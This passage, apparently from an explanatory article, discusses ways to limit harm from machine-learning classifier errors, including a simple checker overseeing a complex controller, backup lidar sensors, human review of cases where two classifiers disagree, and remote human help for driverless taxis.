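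If ten errors would be too harmful, the company can try to limit the damage each one does. Koopman describes a design in which a complex "doer" runs the machine and a simple "checker", written as conventional software, steps in when the machine is about to leave a safe range. For example, a checker can enforce a speed limit even if the doer commands a higher speed. However, a checker that monitors only the car's speed cannot detect that the classifier has missed a pedestrian. Koopman's slides leave open how to assure the safety of perception.

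A different kind of sensor can catch some of these errors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect an object in the road even when darkness hides it from a camera. But some conditions, such as heavy fog, may affect both sensors, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together. A second sensor also has to provide information relevant to the task. Lidar could help a car avoid a person its classifier had mislabelled, but would be little help in telling a digital watch from a stopwatch.

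People can also review the classifier's answers. Checking every image may remove most of the benefit of automation, so companies usually have people check only doubtful cases. If two classifiers each fail on 1% of images and both fail on 0.3%, a person could review every image on which they disagree. Out of a million images, the person would review at least 14,000, and up to 3,000 errors would still get through because both classifiers gave the same wrong answer.

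Koopman lists four things that have to go right when a driverless taxi relies on remote human help. The car must detect when it needs help, and the person must understand the situation, have enough time and control to act, and avoid any mistake that the car cannot correct. Detecting the need for help is especially difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unusual situations. Understanding a complex scene may take the person tens of seconds, and many cars may request help at the same time, for instance during a power cut.

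Human review can also fail after the reviewer has made the right decision. At Kenwood High School, safety staff cancelled the gun alert, but the principal did not notice the cancellation.
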